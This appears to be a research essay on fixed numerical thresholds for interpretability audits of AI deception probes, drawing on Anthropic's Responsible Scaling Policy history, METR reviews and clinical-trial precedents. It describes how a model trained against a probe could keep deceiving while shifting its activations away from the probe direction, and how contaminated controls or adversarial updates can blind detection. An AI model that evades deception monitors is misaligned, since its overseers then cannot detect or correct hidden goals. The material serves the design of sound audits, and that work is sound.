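To get within a quarter of a 1% target, a developer needs 6,400 clean controls. A 0.1% target needs 64,000.

Recalibration restores the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate. If honest scores rise to a mean of 1 while deceptive scores stay at 3, recalibration moves the cut-off from 2.33 to 3.33. False alarms return to 1%, but detection drops from 75% to 37%. The commitment should therefore include a minimum detection rate on model organisms built from the new model. If the audit falls short of that minimum, its result is void, and the developer shouldn't be able to count it as a pass.

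### Whether the clean controls are clean

The guardrail experiments used harmless prompts as controls, and those prompts remain harmless when given to a new model. A deception probe uses the model's own honest answers as controls, so the new model has to generate new answers, and someone has to show that they are honest.

Deceptive answers mislabelled as clean make the audit more lenient. In the original example, if 1% of the supposedly clean answers are deceptive, the 99th percentile rises from 2.33 to about 2.7 and detection falls from 75% to 63%. If 5% are deceptive, detection falls to 20%. An attacker who chooses the contamination can reduce detection much further. When Shire and Kim replaced just 10 of their 1,000 controls with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the recalibrated probe detected less than 2% of harmful requests. Those 10 prompts made up the entire top 1% of the controls,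 which raised the cut-off above every harmless control.

One safeguard is to set the cut-off using tasks where someone can check the answer, such as simple factual questions or agent tasks with a complete log. But these tasks may look unlike the audit's scenarios, and a cut-off set on one kind of text can fail on another. Tsatsos set cut-offs that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in one test set but only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in another. The tasks that are easiest to check may therefore be the least suitable for setting the cut-off. A developer could instead write a harmless version of each audit scenario, with the same setting and style but no reason for the model to lie, and have people check a random sample of the answers.

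The company also mustn't take the controls from the answers it is auditing. If it set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of those answers' scores, the probe would flag about 1% of the answers however dishonest the model was, and every model would pass a 2% limit.

If a company wants to keep its original threshold, it can check whether the threshold still fits. Shire and Kim recounted false alarms on their stored prompts after each update. This caught 94% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved. The rule could be to keep the March threshold unless the recount shows that the false-alarm rate has at least doubled or halved, and to switch to the recipe if it has.

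### Keeping the measure out of training

A recipe for setting the threshold can't make an audit reliable if the developer has trained the model to pass it. If training penalises a high probe score, *w · a*, the model can lower the score by deceiving less, or by still deceiving but with activations *a* that point less in the direction *w*. The penalty is the same either way. Since *w* is one direction among thousands, the model may be able to avoid it without changing much else.

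If training shrinks the gap between honest and deceptive scores from 3 standard deviations to 1, a threshold at the 99th percentile of clean controls still gives 1% false alarms but catches only 9% of deceptive answers. The probe would flag few answers, so the model would look better than before.

Shire and Kim tested a deliberate version of this by training model updates to hide one category of harmful request from a probe. For one of the three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten percentage points while both the AUROC and the estimated false-alarm rate looked normal. Testing on labelled harmful prompts that the attacker hadn't seen exposed all three attempts. Shire and Kim also cite other researchers' work in which a model learned to evade probes and could still evade new ones fitted to its ordinary activations, so refitting the probe afterwards may not restore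 detection.

Anthropic's sketch therefore has the developers keep the learned features out of training altogether. It argues that a model with no training signal about the features has no pressure to suppress them, and would need implausible abilities to work out how to do so without that signal. The sketch acknowledges that the rule could be a significant drawback if training on the features turned out to be useful, and that a weaker promise might be enough.

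A company that makes this promise has to say what the promise covers. A second probe trained on the same examples will probably point in nearly the same direction as the first, so banning only the official probe would achieve little. The ban also has to cover indirect routes, such as using the score to filter training data, choose between snapshots or adjust the rewards. Monitoring during training is harder to classify. If engineers see a deception feature becoming more active and change the reward until it becomes less active, the measure has influenced training even though it was never part of the training objective.

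A separate team would need to hold the fitted probe and the test inputs, and record who saw which scores and when. The method can be public. In the sketch's test of the whole system, the team that builds the misaligned models knows the auditors' pipeline but not which features they monitor. An outside reviewer could compare the access records with the training logs, and the company would have to retire any measure that had leaked into training.

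A failed audit is the hardest case, because the developer will want to fix the model and try again. The developer learns very little about the probe from the failure alone, but much more from seeing which conversations it flagged, and each further attempt adds to that. Some of those details are needed to find the fault. The developer could have them if the company had kept a second audit in reserve, with its own probe and test inputs, to judge the repaired model.

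## How rules fixed in advance have fared in capability testing and clinical trials

No developer is known to have released or blocked a model because a measurement of its internals passed or failed a numerical threshold, so nobody yet knows how well such thresholds work in practice. The nearest precedents are capability thresholds, which AI companies have used since 2023, and clinical trials, where for about two decades researchers have had to specify in advance which outcomes they will measure.

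### If-then rules and the safeguards they produced

A capability threshold is a company's promise that if a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. A limit on an interpretability score would be the same kind of promise. If the score was bad, the company would not release the model.

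Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to define them as models came closer to the abilities that would require them. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, the company would pause.

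When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it reviewed the first two and a half years and concluded that the policy had worked well as internal pressure (Anthropic, 2026). To comply with ASL-3, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, the company built increasingly accurate classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated the full ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such documents.

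This is some of the best evidence that a public limit can get a company to do work it would otherwise put off. The evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a plausible reason to believe it. Making a model resistant to jailbreaks requires cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and they all knew the work mattered because of the published requirement.

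### Tests that could show neither safety nor danger

Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event, which it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act. It found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Several models clearly came close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

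Different tests could also give conflicting results. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model did better than its predecessors on a suite of biology tasks but was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 to participants in an expert trial. Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed the next biological threshold, though it found the evidence less clear than it would have liked. The choice of test mattered here, as it would in an interpretability audit with five possible measures.

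When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, it put the safeguards in place anyway. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, and it was possible because the safeguards were affordable and the company could keep selling the model with them on.

### The threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out

The same approach became harder to apply to AI research and development, where the worry is that models could speed up the creation of their successors. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for this capability into two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. For models that crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misaligned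 models and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

Anthropic had also set benchmark scores in advance. If a model scored below them, the company could rule out, without much further argument, that it had reached the lower threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores in February 2026. That didn't prove the model could replace a researcher, and Anthropic turned to its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees.

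None of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level job with current or near-future scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. But some thought it could already do so with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. An experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test. Whether the model was judged able to automate the job therefore depended partly on what counted as "near-future".

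METR reviewed the risk report that relied on this survey and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Even if the 16 employees were a random sample and all of them said no, up to 17% of their colleagues might have said yes, at 95% confidence. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. Evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, led it to accept that the risk was very low.

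Anthropic had prepared for this difficulty by promising, when it released Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, explaining that it didn't want to rely solely on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The unclear measurement mattered much less because the safeguard no longer depended on it.

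Two weeks later, the rewritten policy dropped the lower threshold. The only remaining threshold for AI research was the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which Anthropic had previously used to define the higher threshold. As Williams and Freund note, the company also stopped committing to an affirmative case, though it recommended that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at the new threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each change, but outsiders saw it remove a threshold within a month of saying it was struggling to rule that threshold out.

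The new threshold soon became hard to apply too. According to Webull, Anthropic said in August that its research wasn't yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but that it was less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the central estimate was that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

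The limit of 2 lies well inside that interval, so even a long investigation with unusual access couldn't establish which side of it Anthropic was on. METR also defines the baseline differently from the policy, using the pace just before October 2025 rather than the pace from 2018 to 2024. The result also depends on whether the threshold counts only the part of the speed-up due to AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that this part is about 80%, and counting only that share would reduce a pace of 1.9 to about 1.7.

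Informed people have read the same findings differently. METR's formal review said only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, while METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it apparently already had. Other readers can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

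### When keeping the promise would mean a pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for its rewrite: ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which concluded that its top standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

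Karnofsky's case for the change starts from what would have happened if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. The company would have needed protection against state-backed attackers, which it couldn't have built in time, so it would have had to pause, possibly for years. Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company would have achieved little, because competitors would have carried on. The pause would also have been hard to justify to outsiders, since the evidence would probably have shown only that nobody could rule out a danger.

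The people assessing the models knew this. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that a model lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wants to remove the pressure by separating risk assessment from any automatic penalty. Under this approach, the company reports the risk candidly and sets ambitious but achievable public goals for itself.

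So a public limit may not lead to better measurement if the penalty for crossing it is too severe. A moderate penalty gives a company reason to find out whether its test is accurate, but a company facing a ruinous one has reason to prefer a test that never triggers it. An interpretability limit that held up a release until someone had investigated the flagged transcripts would probably be closer to a moderate penalty. Requiring the company to stop all training until it had solved deception would be an extreme example of a ruinous one.

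Critics replied that Anthropic had let people treat the old policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make coordination between companies and governments harder. The old policy had an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency" and was later extended to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the clause was in a footnote, while the main text described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression this gave.

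Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but came to like it more as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and added other measures. They think the third option was best, because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally.

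They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also say it could have bound itself to less burdensome commitments, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it deploys a sufficiently capable model. Their final complaint is that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

Karnofsky's argument is much stronger against a unilateral pause than against thresholds in general. Anthropic kept an unconditional commitment to the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had already found manageable. In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the rest "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

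### How few of the rules contained numbers

Anthropic's policy was more specific than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic's policy before the rewrite, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

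The companies scored especially low on measurable limits. All 12 scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept, and none expressed it as a combination of probability and severity. Eight scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds for dangerous abilities. None scored above 10% on quantitative targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

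The rules for misalignment, the subject of most interpretability audits, were among the vaguest. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Google DeepMind declined to attach a risk tolerance to its misalignment levels because it considered them exploratory. OpenAI likewise sets no thresholds for its Research Categories.

Stelling and colleagues also report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version, released in August 2025, left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's limits on cybersecurity tests. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the limits because of Grok 4, but xAI published no explanation, so outsiders can't rule that out.

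The study scores only what companies wrote. A company that made detailed promises and broke them would still score well, and one with strong private controls would score badly if its document was short. The scoring also requires judgment, although Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for all 780 scores. Neither problem much affects their finding about numerical limits, since it is fairly easy to check whether a document contains one.

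### Bad numbers, weak tests or no enforcement

The record of capability thresholds is weak evidence that numerical rules fail, because companies have seldom used them. Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research described a job, and the numbers were in the benchmark levels used to rule out that a model had reached it. Those levels worked as intended, showing that Anthropic could no longer make an easy argument for safety. But Anthropic had no default for that situation. It could have had a rule that any model reaching the benchmark levels counts as over the threshold until better evidence shows otherwise.

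Weak tests explain much more of the trouble with fixed thresholds in capability testing. Quick biology tests became too easy, slow ones finished too late, and METR's estimate of the pace of research ranged from below the limit to above it. An interpretability threshold would probably have similar trouble, and a favourable result would be harder to interpret, because a deception probe that flags nothing may mean the model is honest or that the probe missed its lies, whereas a model that solves a difficult task without help clearly has the ability.

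Better tests wouldn't have been enough, because Anthropic wrote the rules, judged whether its models had met them and rewrote them when it thought they no longer made sense. After the first year it reported several lapses, including evaluations completed three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It responded to the delay by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The lapses were minor, and the company deserves credit for disclosing them, but no outsider could have insisted on a different remedy.

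thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. thezvi also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the limit. If that is right, the threshold has little effect of its own, because the developer acts on its judgment in both cases.

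California's SB-53 now provides limited enforcement. A large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such a law makes promises more credible, but it may also encourage companies to promise less, because a company that writes "we may pause" is much harder to fine than one that writes "we will pause above 2%".

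### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has a longer record of rules that constrain what researchers can claim. A clinical trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. Registration requires researchers to name a primary outcome in a public database beforehand, which is meant to stop them from choosing the main result after seeing the data.

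*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looks for the effect of registration in trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. It covers the 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease from 1970 to 2012 that met its criteria. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, after registration had become standard.

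The timing alone doesn't show that registration caused the fall, because much else changed in those decades. Ordinary treatment improved, for example, leaving less room for a new drug to help. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations and found that the share of trials comparing the treatment with a placebo had not changed, and that industry sponsorship made no difference to the chance of a positive result.

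The later trials provide more direct evidence. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%), depending on how many of the two successful trials were among the 12. That is close to the 57% from before 2000. Choosing outcomes this way could therefore account for most of the difference between the two periods, though this doesn't prove that the earlier researchers did so.

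For an AI developer with several internal measures, the heart trials suggest that naming one in advance could remove many favourable results.

### Outcomes that changed after registration

Registration works only if somebody compares the final report with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals. All five journals had endorsed guidelines requiring researchers to report their planned outcomes and explain any changes. For each trial, the team found the outcomes specified beforehand, checked whether the article reported them, and looked for undeclared additions.

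On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them. The team judged that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction, and sent the journal a letter about each one. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

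Some of the changes may have been harmless, and a discrepancy doesn't show that the researchers intended to mislead. The results also don't contradict those of Kaplan and Irvin, who studied large, publicly funded trials in one field. But the results do show that most people can fail to follow a rule fully even when respected institutions endorse it. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol written before the trial began.

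The team could still detect the changes because the registries were public and dated. A registered plan for an AI audit would likewise need someone outside the company with the time and standing to check the system card against it. Unlike a journal that ignores a correction, a developer that ignores one has a stake in the product being tested.

### Drugs that passed the test and raised deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows a limit of rules fixed in advance. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress those beats, and many doctors prescribed them, reasonably believing this would save lives.

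The trial tested that belief. Each patient first tried the drugs and continued to the main comparison only if one of them cut extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo.

Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months:

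| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm failure | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one additional death for every 21 patients who took them, even though they had met a strict numerical standard, fixed in advance, for suppressing extra heartbeats in every one of those patients. Registering the standard publicly or having outsiders check it would have made no difference, because the measure was wrong for the purpose. Extra heartbeats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not remove the danger, and the drugs created a new one.

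A deception score could mislead in the same way if a developer trained a model until the score fell below the limit. To find out whether the model had become more honest, the developer would have to measure deception separately, as the heart researchers counted deaths.

The trial also had an independent monitoring board, a safeguard that a fixed limit on heartbeats couldn't provide. The board examined the results as they accumulated and recommended stopping the two drugs early, in 1989. Its members could act because they were tracking the outcome that mattered and didn't work for the companies that sold the drugs.

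The three medical cases support naming an outcome in advance as a way to make it harder to report only the good results. This works only if somebody checks, and it gives no reason to think that the chosen outcome is the right one.

### Where patients and models differ

Heart researchers could settle the question because deaths are easy to recognise and were frequent enough to count. Nobody has an equally clear record of which frontier models have hidden goals. If a fault first appeared in a rare, high-stakes situation, a developer might learn only after the harm that its measure was wrong.

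A developer also has only one finished model and a few related ones, whereas a clinical trial can randomise 1,500 patients. Developers replace their models within months, while a drug stays the same after its trial. A model may also change its behaviour when it recognises a test, but patients can't lower their death rate by recognising that they are in a trial.

In other ways AI researchers have an advantage, because they can copy a model, change one activation at a time and build faulty versions on purpose, none of which a doctor can do with a patient.

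The burden of proof also differs between drug trials and audits. A drug company normally has to show that its product works before selling it. A small or badly measured trial will usually fail to find a benefit, so the company has a reason to measure well. In an audit for hidden faults, a poor measure usually finds nothing, and the model then passes under a simple limit. Such a limit could therefore give an AI developer a reason to use an insensitive test. Requiring an audit to detect a minimum share of planted faults before it can count as a pass would restore the incentive to measure well.
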